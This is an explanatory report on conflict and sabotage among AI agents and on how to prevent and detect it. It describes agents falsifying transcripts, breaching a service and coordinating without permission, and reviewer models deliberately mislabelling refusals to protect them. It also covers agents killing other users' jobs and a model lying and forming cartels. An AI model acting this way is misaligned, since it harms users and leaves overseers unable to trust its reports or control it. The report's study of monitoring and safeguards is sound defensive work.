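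The true share is probably higher than 7%, since the automated search missed some cases that the investigators found in other ways. More careful falsification would also be harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues think they would have seen some cases of intermediate severity if any agent had gone much further. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that an agent did so undetected.

Ordinary gaps affected far more transcripts. Most of them lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because the agent's software environment had reset. The investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

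The choice of transcripts mattered even more. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 selected transcripts, but these contained only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. An early search for deception missed the falsified entries. The investigators found them only on their third visit, when they had a nearly complete set of transcripts. If they had stopped after the second visit, their report would have left out an important part of the incident, even though nobody had tried to mislead them.

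### When the reviewer is also an agent

Many of these transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, although some of the attackers had run on the same model. These reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

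The reviewers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second reviewer look at the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The investigators noticed no outright lie by a reviewer but weren't confident that they would have detected one.

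A reviewer may also deliberately give a wrong verdict. Lynch and colleagues tested this with 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help run a mass surveillance system. Another model had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", depending on whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version of the test, the researchers told the reviewer that its "non-compliant" labels would be used to train such refusals out of future models.

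In this version, five Claude models made 90 attempts each, and their error rates ranged from 62% to 86%. The researchers then reversed the consequence, so that a "compliant" label would count against the behaviour. Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 86% to 17%, and Opus 4.8's fell from 74% to 3%. The transcripts were the same in both versions, so the models' labels depended heavily on how they expected people to use those labels. In some of the written reasoning, the reviewer acknowledged that Sonnet had refused and then chose "compliant" to protect the refusal.

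Models from four other developers gave the wrong label in only 1% to 14% of attempts. They may not be more honest in general, because the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models often defend. Other models might mislabel transcripts to protect something else.

A stricter definition of non-compliance reduced the Claude models' error rates to between 7% and 23%, though several of them then often refused to give a label at all. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly declined, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 27% of attempts. A refusal harms oversight much less than a wrong label, because people can see that the review is missing.

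The problem also appeared in a longer task, in which an agent tested another model, wrote a report and added a label. Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs and Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. In one run, Opus 4.6 accurately described the other model's refusal in its report, then labelled it "compliant". Someone who saw only a table of labels would not know about the refusal. People have to rely more on such tables as they supervise more agents.

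Lynch and colleagues warn that one agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and that a reviewing agent might cover for it because it shares the objection. They observed the two failures separately, in different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the covert saboteur in their simulations, but as a reviewer it gave the wrong label in only about 1% of attempts. The Claude models mislabelled open refusals, not covert sabotage. A reviewer also has no obvious reason to protect an agent that kills a colleague's process over a programming language. The risk is greater when the saboteur acts on a moral objection that the reviewer is likely to share, especially if both are copies of one model.

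### Open conflict is easier to notice than cooperation

Many conflicts between agents are too obvious to stay hidden for long. People will notice a live service that keeps switching between Rust and TypeScript, or a locked account. The agent that deleted other jobs at Anthropic was discovered because of the deletions.

But people can notice that something is wrong without finding out what. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents used the package store so heavily that it broke down. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access. It also replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased an earlier message board. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and a day later the agents were exchanging messages again on a new board. They needed only the permissions for installing software, which the repair had left in place.

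Some agents also admitted what they had done, and press coverage featured the apologies that followed many of the truces. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) opens with one agent's admission that it had behaved badly. In *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), the Chinese outlet 新智元 reports that the agents called people back to clean up.

The claim that the rival agents didn't tell their users what they had done is unconfirmed, because Anthropic doesn't say what each agent told its own user. Some agents asked for a person, so it's unlikely that all of them tried to hide the fight. But the agents left their apologies in text files and in notes on code changes, which a user might never open. Anthropic also doesn't report how many episodes included an apology. It mentions apologies only in connection with truces, and most episodes with Sonnet 4.6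 and Opus 4.6 didn't end in a truce.

By contrast, when Wijk and colleagues searched all the OpenAI agents' transcripts, they found no attempts to alert a person to the cheating or the attack, although many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Three to six agents considered alerting someone.

One possible reason for the difference is that agents with contradictory instructions can benefit from calling a person to decide between them, while agents that are cheating together have nothing to gain from calling someone who would probably stop them. If so, people are more likely to hear about conflict between agents than about agents cooperating against people's wishes. The comparison is weak evidence, however, because the two groups used different companies' models and had very different tasks.

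Only a few OpenAI agents considered raising the alarm. One decided that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, none mentioned a fear of being stopped. None of them looked for another way to reach a person. Some agents posted their concerns on the message board instead, including one that had found a private key in the logs and called for urgent containment.

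## Preventing conflict: separate workspaces, limited permissions and arbitration

People may not notice a conflict between agents, or may blame the wrong cause, so it is better to prevent conflicts. Conflicts have several causes, and most safeguards remove only one.

| Safeguard | Cause it removes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate workspaces | Agents change each other's files | Tested, mixed results |
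| Limited permissions | Agents can end each other's programs or access | Mostly proposed |
| A named owner for each resource | Nobody knows who may change what | Tested as a written rule, which agents often broke |
| Telling agents about each other | Agents take each other for intruders or faults | Only message channels tested |
| Checking instructions before launch | Contradictory orders | Proposed |
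| A lead agent that decides | Nobody sets priorities | Tested, helped in some settings |
| Stopping to ask a person | Agents treat each other as obstacles | Proposed |
| One agent for all users | Several agents compete | Tested, usually did better |
| Reputation | Agents lose nothing by harming others | Proposed |
| Training for coordination | Agents ignore each other's goals | In use, effects unclear |

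Most of the tests measured how well agents did their work, not how often they sabotaged each other, so the results are only indirect evidence about sabotage.

### Separate workspaces

Developers often give each coding agent its own git worktree, a separate working copy of a project's files. The agent edits its copy, and somebody later merges the changes into the main version. This stops agents from overwriting each other's files by accident. It might also have prevented the conflict between the maths agents, which began when they ended up in the same directory.

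*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) tested worktrees with a manager agent that divided the work among several others. On Commit0-Lite, a benchmark in which agents write Python libraries, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent scored 53.1%. A team that shared one workspace and was told to keep out of each other's files scored 56.1%, and a team with worktrees scored 59.1%. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the scores were 57.2%, 55.5% and 63.3% respectively. The worktree teams cost about four times as much as a single agent on the first benchmark and twice as much on the second. They also took longer, even though the agents worked in parallel.

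Worktrees postpone some conflicts instead of preventing them. One agent may write code that calls a function while another changes what the function expects. Each copy works on its own, but the merged program fails. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, therefore kept all agents in one workspace and had a program called STORM check every edit. If any file had changed since the agent read it, STORM rejected the edit and showed the agent the new content. It then briefly reserved the file for that agent so two agents couldn't keep invalidating each other's edits.

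With Sonnet 4.6 on Commit0-Lite, STORM teams passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 63.8% for worktree teams and 66.4% for a single agent. With the other two models, a single agent narrowly beat STORM on this measure, though STORM teams passed more tests in total. Worktree teams did worse than a single agent with all three models, which contradicts Geng and Neubig's result with an older model, so it is unclear whether worktrees improve on a single agent.

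In both studies, all the agents worked towards the same result. STORM would do little to prevent conflict between agents with opposed tasks. An agent told to move a program to Rust would have to read the latest TypeScript version first, but could still replace it.

Worktrees also leave much unprotected. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code stops an agent in a worktree from editing the main copy. But the worktrees share the repository's version history, and if a user permanently approves a command in one, the approval usually applies in all. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, adds that separate copies of the code don't protect a shared database, test environment or cloud account, and recommends separating these too where practical.

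Separation also can't help when the agents' tasks concern the same thing. In Anthropic's migration experiment, the agents came into conflict despite having separate virtual machines.

### Agents that have to share

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when agents must share something limited. They did the work as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Each agent served a different user, and the users' requests competed but left room for compromise. The researchers built four simulated environments:

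- **Token budget:** Agents for 4 to 16 researchers run overnight jobs on a shared allowance that is too small for all of them. Any agent can shrink or kill any job.
- **Merge queue:** Four agents each try to get a code fix merged before a deadline, but share one or two machines that run the required tests.
- **Clinic:** Between 17 and 52 agents book urgent patients into a full calendar. To do so, they have to move routine appointments and rebook those patients.
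- **Group orders:** Agents for 4 to 16 people fill a shared food order or travel booking. One person has a particular request, such as having only a side dish so that the budget stretches further for the others.

The researchers compared teams of such agents, which could message each other, with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. They used 77 scenarios and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, although not every model took part in every environment. These are the average results for the two Claude models:

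| Environment and measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |
| Group orders: request honoured | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

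The other developers' models mostly showed the same pattern, but the gap depended on how the information reached the agents. In the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 92.6% with one agent to 56.9% with a team when the facts about a patient arrived in several calls. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, it fell only from 96.8% to 92.8%.

The teams failed for different reasons in each environment. With the token budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Other agents were too forceful. Those based on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models killed or shrank other users' jobs, without agreement or notice, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

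Many of these takeovers were probably sabotage, since an agent that kills a job can foresee that the job's owner will lose it. A Claude model judged whether the owner had agreed, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so a company that measured only the total value of the finished jobs would see no problem.

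In the clinic, facts often reached the wrong agent. In one scenario, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin calls to move a routine test. His daughter calls another agent about her inhaler and mentions that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test that day. But missing information explains only part of the failures. When facts were scattered, Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients in time, and for 80% of those patients, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

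The main problem with group orders was timing. In 94% to 99% of the runs in which a team placed an order, the agent that placed it had been sent the special request. But the agent had seen the request in only 47% to 67% of these runs, because messages didn't enter its context until a later turn.

### Why no fix worked everywhere

For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise. Teams of every size did better with a lead. When the researchers told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value for the resources used, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. But this comparison favours the lead, because the researchers had told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone.

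In the hardest merge-queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the Opus 5 teams' results from 65% of the best possible value to 38%, and the Sonnet 5 teams' from 55% to 44%. When the researchers gave everyone the release manager's order of priority and had the lead drop the last fix at once, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents did just as well without a lead if they knew the order. Sonnet 5 agents reached only 67% with the order alone, but 95% when the researchers also told them to drop the last fix. The researchers ran these variants only about five times per scenario.

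In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough to improve results. The researchers told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on facts they heard from other callers, and to book before doing anything else. The success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both did better than the coordinator, which didn't receive these instructions.

The researchers reran failed group-order cases, both unchanged and with different fixes. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of the unchanged reruns. Letting only a lead place the order made little difference (47.4%), but blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. For Sonnet 5, the three figures were 30.3%, 29.4% and 62.3%.

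Each fix supplied something that one environment lacked. The budget teams needed somebody to set priorities, and a lead did so. The agent placing a group order needed to read a message it had already received, and appointing a lead didn't ensure that it would. In the merge queue, a lead that didn't know the priorities couldn't supply them. A company therefore has to find out why its agents fail before choosing a remedy, and the reason may change when it switches models.

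### Limited permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the powers its current task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends adjusting these powers as the task changes and requiring explicit authorisation for any others. The most important limits for preventing sabotage are on commands that end other agents' programs, delete their jobs or change their accounts. Operating systems normally stop ordinary users from doing these things to each other, but agents in the migration experiment had root access.

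Such limits work whatever the agent's motives, even if an outsider has hijacked it. Anthropic hasn't reported running the migration experiment without root access, so nobody knows whether the agents would have settled sooner or found other ways to fight. They could probably still have replaced each other's versions, because their task required permission to deploy.

Agents don't reliably limit themselves to the power they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *AuthorityLens* (2026) warns that a new subagent may copy existing powers, so an orchestrator with root access could start ten subagents that also have root access. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends limiting each subagent to what its subtask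 requires.

The token-budget experiment tested a narrow version of this safeguard. When only the lead could make changes to jobs, the other agents could not kill each other's jobs. But teams also did better when the lead could only advise, so the improvement in value probably came mostly from the lead's priorities. Preventing takeovers may still be worthwhile for the users whose jobs would have been killed.

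Strict limits can also block legitimate work. The clinic's agents had to cancel appointments that other agents managed, so banning this completely would have left urgent patients without appointments. Instead, the clinic's software prompted an agent to confirm such a cancellation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging limits by how often they block legitimate actions, how much they burden users and how much delay they cause, as well as by the attacks they stop.

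### A named owner for each shared resource

When nobody has authority over a shared resource, each agent can reasonably assume that its own instructions apply. Hall proposes naming one task as the owner of each shared interface, database structure or configuration. The owner would hold a short, renewable lease that everyone can see, so an abandoned session couldn't block the others for long. Before starting, agents would also declare what they expect to change.

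Hall's full proposal is untested, but Paliskara and colleagues tried a written ownership rule for group orders. It barred agents from changing another user's items unless that user's agent had agreed, and other rules barred them from ordering too early. The rules raised how often teams honoured the request, from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Yet an agent still made a change that went against the request in 73% of Opus 5 runs and 58% of Sonnet 5 runs. When such a change affected another user's items, over 90% of the time it came before that user's agent had sent any message to the agent making it.

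An owner's rights are more secure if the software enforces them, but other agents then have to wait when an owner is slow or has crashed. Dividing ownership by file is simple, and *ParallelPilot* (2026) found that 11 of 14 developers split up code and tasks so that their agents wouldn't touch each other's work. But the owner of one file can still break another agent's program by changing something the program depends on.

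### Telling agents about each other

A company could give each agent a notice listing the other agents, their tasks and how to reach them, at almost no cost. The migration agents lacked this information, but the effect of such a notice on these fights is untested.

A notice alone is unlikely to be enough. In the token-budget experiment, agents took over others' jobs even though they could look up and message the agents assigned to them. Messaging did help there, as Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible value with a message channel and only 7% without one. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without the channel, at 81.0% compared with 69.5%. They could still leave notes in patients' records, which may have been a better way to share facts than messages.

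Research on pairs of coding agents also suggests that communication is of limited help. According to CooperBench's documentation on Mintlify, success rates fell by about half when two agents had to cooperate. The agents used up to 20% of their tokens on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate.

### Checking instructions before launch

To catch contradictory orders like those in the migration experiment, a company could keep a register of running tasks and the resources each one will change, and hold back any new task that overlaps with an existing one. It could detect some conflicts by comparing what the tasks need with what is available, as in one token-budget scenario where the jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million.

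This is only a proposal, but it would remove the contradiction before any agent started work. But somebody would have to see every team's instructions and resolve the overlaps, many of them harmless. The check would miss launch errors and conflicts with agents from outside the company.

### Arbitration, and when to stop and ask

These safeguards won't prevent every conflict. When one occurs, an arbiter decides between the agents, so neither needs to sabotage the other to prevail. If the decision depends on what the company wants, such as whether its backend should be in Rust or TypeScript, the obvious choice of arbiter is a person with authority over the competing tasks. But agents can do a lot of damage before a person answers, so an arbitration system also needs a way to freeze the disputed resource.

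An arbiter agent is faster. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, a separate agent made the final decision on whether each reported flaw was genuine and new. But judging a technical claim is easier than choosing between two users' wishes. The merge-queue results suggest that an agent can make that choice well only if people have told it their priorities. A central arbiter is also a valuable target, because whoever hijacks it can decide every dispute.

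A company could also let agents settle a dispute by tournament, as some Mythos 5 agents did, but have a person choose the criterion.

Arbitration only works if agents ask for it. Hall proposes that an agent stop and ask when it needs to change something that belongs to another task. This rule addresses the habit of treating other agents as obstacles, and a company can easily add it to an agent's instructions. Experience with the group-order rules suggests that some agents would ignore it.

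The rule to stop can also do harm. The most successful clinic instructions told agents to book an urgent patient first and message colleagues afterwards, because the patient could lose the appointment if the agent waited. The agents could safely act alone because the clinic had already decided that urgent patients come before routine ones and that whoever moves an appointment must rebook it. Where a company can't set such rules in advance, stopping makes the most sense before an action that is hard to undo or that takes away another agent's access.

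### Using a single agent

A company can avoid conflict between agents by using only one. In *Worse Together*, a single agent usually did better than a team, though it had the advantage of seeing every request at once. In Liu and colleagues' coding tests, a single agent was also the most cost-effective option. If one agent received all three migration instructions, it would probably notice that they conflict.

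But serving several people is hard for a single agent too. *Muses-Bench* tests how models handle users with different authority, private information and conflicting goals. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 85.6%, and no model scored above 64.8% at arranging meetings. One model scored 99.6% for keeping secrets but only 60.1% for usefulness. An agent that serves everyone also needs access to everyone's private information, so hijacking that one agent exposes all its users.

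A single agent also loses the benefits of parallel work, and it isn't an option when users belong to different companies. But it is probably the best safeguard for tasks that one agent can finish in time and whose users can share information, so convenience alone doesn't justify using a team of agents.

### Reputation and training

People often refrain from harming colleagues because others will remember it, but Anthropic points out that agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A lasting record of broken agreements could discourage sabotage and help other agents choose whom to trust. This remains a proposal, and Anthropic notes that anyone can copy an agent or give it a new purpose, so a bad record might not follow the agent that earned it. A saboteur could also damage a rival's reputation by acting under its name.

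Developers can instead train models to work together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that they would, because fixed roles written into instructions don't adapt well to new tasks. Anthropic blames the worst fights on agents ignoring what others are trying to do, and training could address this.

Anderson argues that each way of training agents has its own danger. Training them to cooperate may make them defer to a group even when the group is doing wrong. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents was an important reason its agents deferred to each other during the Hugging Face incident. Mythos 5 may be another example. It made peace in nearly all migration episodes, but during tests by the UK AI Security Institute its agents used public code repositories to coordinate across runs without permission.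 Neither case shows how much of the behaviour came from training.

Training agents to compete may increase conflict between them. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents and to run a business, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated market. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, which makes this better evidence than the OpenAI case, but it doesn't show which kind was responsible. Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist exploitation may hold their goals so firmly that people find them harder to correct.

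A third approach rewards each agent for its share of the group's success. Anderson expects this to encourage agents to exaggerate their own contributions or hide their work so that others can't take credit for it. Having another model penalise bad behaviour may not solve these problems, because if sabotage or collusion still earns a high reward, training may teach agents to hide it.

### Testing before deployment

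A company can look for these problems before its agents do real work. In their guidance for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues address companies that control all the agents involved. They describe six types of failure, two of which closely match the migration fight: agents may make wrong assumptions about what others know or want, and agents that each pursue a reasonable goal may produce a bad result together.

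They recommend testing in stages to limit the harm agents can do until there is evidence that they work. A company would start with simulations, compare the results with a suitable baseline and have testers try to provoke failures. It would keep collecting data as the agents move into real use. For a migration, it could first give agents contradictory orders on a copy of the backend and compare their results with a single agent's, then test them on a service that few people depend on.

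The guidance covers how to find and analyse risks, and leaves the choice of remedy to the company. It focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones, which might behave well if they recognise that they are in a simulation. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues turned 74 of their scenarios into a benchmark called MAMUBench, and running each scenario once with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Even then, a simulation covers only the conflicts its designers thought to include.

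## Detecting interference: group-level monitoring, protected records and alarms to people

While its agents are at work, a company also has to notice conflicts that its tests didn't anticipate. The usual tool is a monitor, a program that reads what an agent does and flags suspicious steps. The UK AI Security Institute writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one frontier AI agent typically monitors another by reading its actions and the reasoning text where it plans them.

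### What a single transcript leaves out

If one agent stops another's program, the first agent's transcript may contain only a routine clean-up and the other's only a crash, so a monitor that reads just one of them can miss the interference.

Agents can also divide a harmful job between them. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an orchestrator that splits such a job into small requests and sends each to a different subagent. A monitor can see the harm only by reading the transcripts together. Makins, Angelini and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Control*, found that as more agents coordinated an attack, monitoring them individually became less likely to catch any of them. Anderson knew of no method in use in August 2026 that did anything other than monitor agents individually.

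Makins and colleagues studied agents that work together to attack their operator. Sabotage between agents, by contrast, often has a single culprit. That agent's transcript contains the whole act but doesn't show the monitor how it affected the victim.

### Matching one agent's action with another's failure

Group-level monitoring puts the records of all agents and machines in one place. Every entry needs a time, an account and the resource involved, such as a file or a process. When one agent's work fails, a program searches the records for anything other accounts did to the same resource shortly before the failure.

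Suppose agent A has to speed up some software tests on a server where agent B compiles a nightly sales report. The server's log contains these lines:

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | Agent B | Starts the sales report as process 4127 |
| 02:14:50 | Agent A | Ends process 4127 |
| 02:15:22 | Agent B | Starts the report again as process 4163 |
| 02:15:36 | Agent A | Looks up who owns process 4163 |
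| 02:15:40 | Agent A | Ends process 4163 |

In its transcript, A notes that it freed some memory and the tests now run faster. B notes in its own transcript that the report crashed twice, probably because of a memory fault. A monitor reading either transcript alone would find little to flag, but the process numbers link both crashes to A's commands. A could have killed the first process by mistake, but it looked up the owner before killing the second, which is strong evidence that it knew whose work it was stopping. Someone should then read A's transcript to find out how it interpreted the result of that lookup.

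This case is easy because the log records which account ended each process. If A instead changes a shared database and B's report comes out wrong later, the program has to search a stretch of time, and a long stretch will include changes by innocent agents. If other agents change the database once a minute on average, at random moments, the 30 seconds before a failure will contain at least one of their changes 39% of the time (1 − e^−0.5), and the hour before it almost always will. Searching only for changes to the records that B read shortens the list of suspects.

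The method also needs accurate clocks and a separate account for each agent. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of the OpenAI agents' activity, which may have introduced small errors. A search by shared resource misses a false figure sent in a message between agents, unless the company stores the messages too and can trace the figure to its source.

Some interference only appears in data pooled across agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a company with 45 agents that pass cases to each other. The company expects a single agent to resolve 85% of cases and only 2% to need three agents. The pooled records show that a single agent resolves only 67%, while 18% loop between several agents. Each handover might look sensible in the transcript of the agent that made it.

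*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) proposes automating such checks with control charts, which are already used in factories. A control chart tracks a measure over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. Groups of agents change as they work, and the paper's simulations indicate that the range has to adapt with them. However, if interference rises slowly, the range may adapt to that too, and the chart may raise no alarm. A chart also can't identify the agent responsible, so it is best used to decide when to start a detailed search.

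A company can combine only the records it has, and its monitors cannot inspect the internal workings of agents that belong to other firms. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that firms whose agents deal with each other make shared incident reports mandatory, because otherwise each firm may have to discover the same failure for itself. These reports can warn other firms only after the first one has been harmed. The Cooperative AI Foundation is still seeking to fund research on how to detect unsafe behaviour in groups of agents and trace it to its source when only part of the activity is visible.

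### Records that agents cannot change

Joined records are useful only if they are accurate. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) argues that companies should treat an agent's transcript, including its reasoning, as untrusted input and protect the recording systems as critical to security.

One way to protect records of agents' commands is to have a program outside the agents' reach record each command where it runs, then immediately copy the entry to a machine that the agents can't log into. That machine accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a short fingerprint computed from the one before, so that altering or removing an entry creates a detectable mismatch. Copying entries immediately also protects them from accidents, such as the resets that left gaps in the OpenAI agents' transcripts.

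Protected records would expose an agent that deletes its traces, but they wouldn't correct an entry that was false when it arrived. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident made their transcripts show a different command from the one that ran, and a tamper-proof archive would have preserved the false version. A company therefore needs a second record from another source, such as the server's log, to compare with the transcript.

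METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR began the collection for a risk report covering February and March 2026. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could catch every case "if applied".

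In July, agents falsified transcripts in small tests that succeeded, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR's judgement on its 44 cases still stands, but extending it to new cases is less safe because a monitor can no longer assume that every command in a transcript really ran. The collection was also a favourable sample from the start because it contains only incidents that somebody caught and described. METR can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

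OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's monitors did not run on the evaluations in which the incident took place. OpenAI believes that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic as a guide to future incidents, since OpenAI used hindsight from this one to improve its monitor. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the UK AI Security Institute had no purpose-built real-time monitoring for its own test, which went wrong the same summer.

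### Checking the system itself

A company can also check the agents' results directly instead of relying on what the agents report. A program can request a page from the live service, recalculate a sales total from the original orders, or compare a file with the approved version. A comparison of files exposed Gemini's invented measurements in the simulated AI company.

Such a check can find damage no matter which agent caused it or what the transcripts contain. It doesn't identify the culprit, and it can miss brief damage. If a program checks a service every ten minutes and a rival agent takes the service down for two minutes at a random moment, the program has an 80% chance of missing the outage. A check also needs something reliable to compare with. If an agent's summary is the only surviving version of a document, there is no original to compare it with.

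A disguised program can pass a check of its name or version, so it is safer to test for something only the right version can do.

Checks of this kind will probably become more important because agents' reasoning is getting harder to use as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 2 December 2026 that, in its pre-release tests of models, several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language. This leaves less evidence for monitors that judge motives from written reasoning, but checks that use server logs or recalculated totals work as well as before.

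### Monitors built on a different model

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their mistakes or sympathies. Claude reviewers, for instance, often protected other Claude agents by mislabelling their refusals. Anderson argues that when a situation leads one copy of a model to misbehave, other copies are likely to misbehave too. Monitors should therefore always be different models from the agents, which they usually are, and ideally come from a different model family, which is less common.

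In the investigation at OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol read most of the transcripts for the investigators after taking part in the attack itself. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm this.

A monitor from another model family could catch a false verdict that comes from loyalty to particular values. It helps less with ordinary mistakes, because models from different developers share many of them. The best available outside model may also understand the work less well than the agents do, or the company may not want to send confidential code to another developer. A second model that reads the same incomplete transcript also has the same gaps. Anderson adds that nobody yet knows whether ideas that spread among agents can also reach the monitors that read their messages.

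### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what Anthropic changed after Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. In the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations, a classifier now looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks these actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a similar classifier in some of its training. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents, and is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. Such a control might have applied to the unmonitored agent that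 deleted other jobs at Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's equivalent, which works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in trial-and-error training or evaluations. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks while it made these and other changes, and held back some larger runs for longer. One of those larger runs restarted on 28 August, according to eWeek's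 *GPT-6 Astra*.

Both companies designed these systems mainly with escapes and break-ins in mind. OpenAI's investigators also look for "destructive behavior", which could include killing another agent's process. But neither announcement describes a step that matches one agent's actions with another's failures, so an agent that stopped another agent's job inside a sealed test environment might go unnoticed.

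Outsiders can't easily judge how well the monitoring works. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's account of its risks in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the company's internal report to work from. They expect later reviews to have different terms.

### Which events should raise an alarm

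Some events are rare enough in ordinary work to justify an immediate alarm. Examples include an agent ending a process, deleting a job or disabling an account that belongs to another agent, or changing what the system records. An alarm is also justified when two agents keep undoing each other's changes, when a report contradicts a check of the real system, or when many agents stop at about the same time. Other unusual changes, such as a gradual rise in failed jobs, can wait for a daily summary.

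OpenAI's security monitoring finally exposed the company's agents on 19 July, when it flagged unusual activity involving credentials for the package store. A team had already noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage didn't grasp what this meant. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and which teams must respond.

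Even a quick alarm may come too late. Rein cites a case where OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. By then, most of the migration fights between Anthropic's newer models would have been over.

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something concerning. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The two steps can take up to an hour, during which an agent sending 30 requests per second, like those in Anthropic's queue experiment, would send 108,000 requests. For actions that are fast or hard to undo, software has to intervene first and notify a person afterwards, as Anthropic's classifier does. OpenAI eventually wants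 fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

### Who may pause the agents

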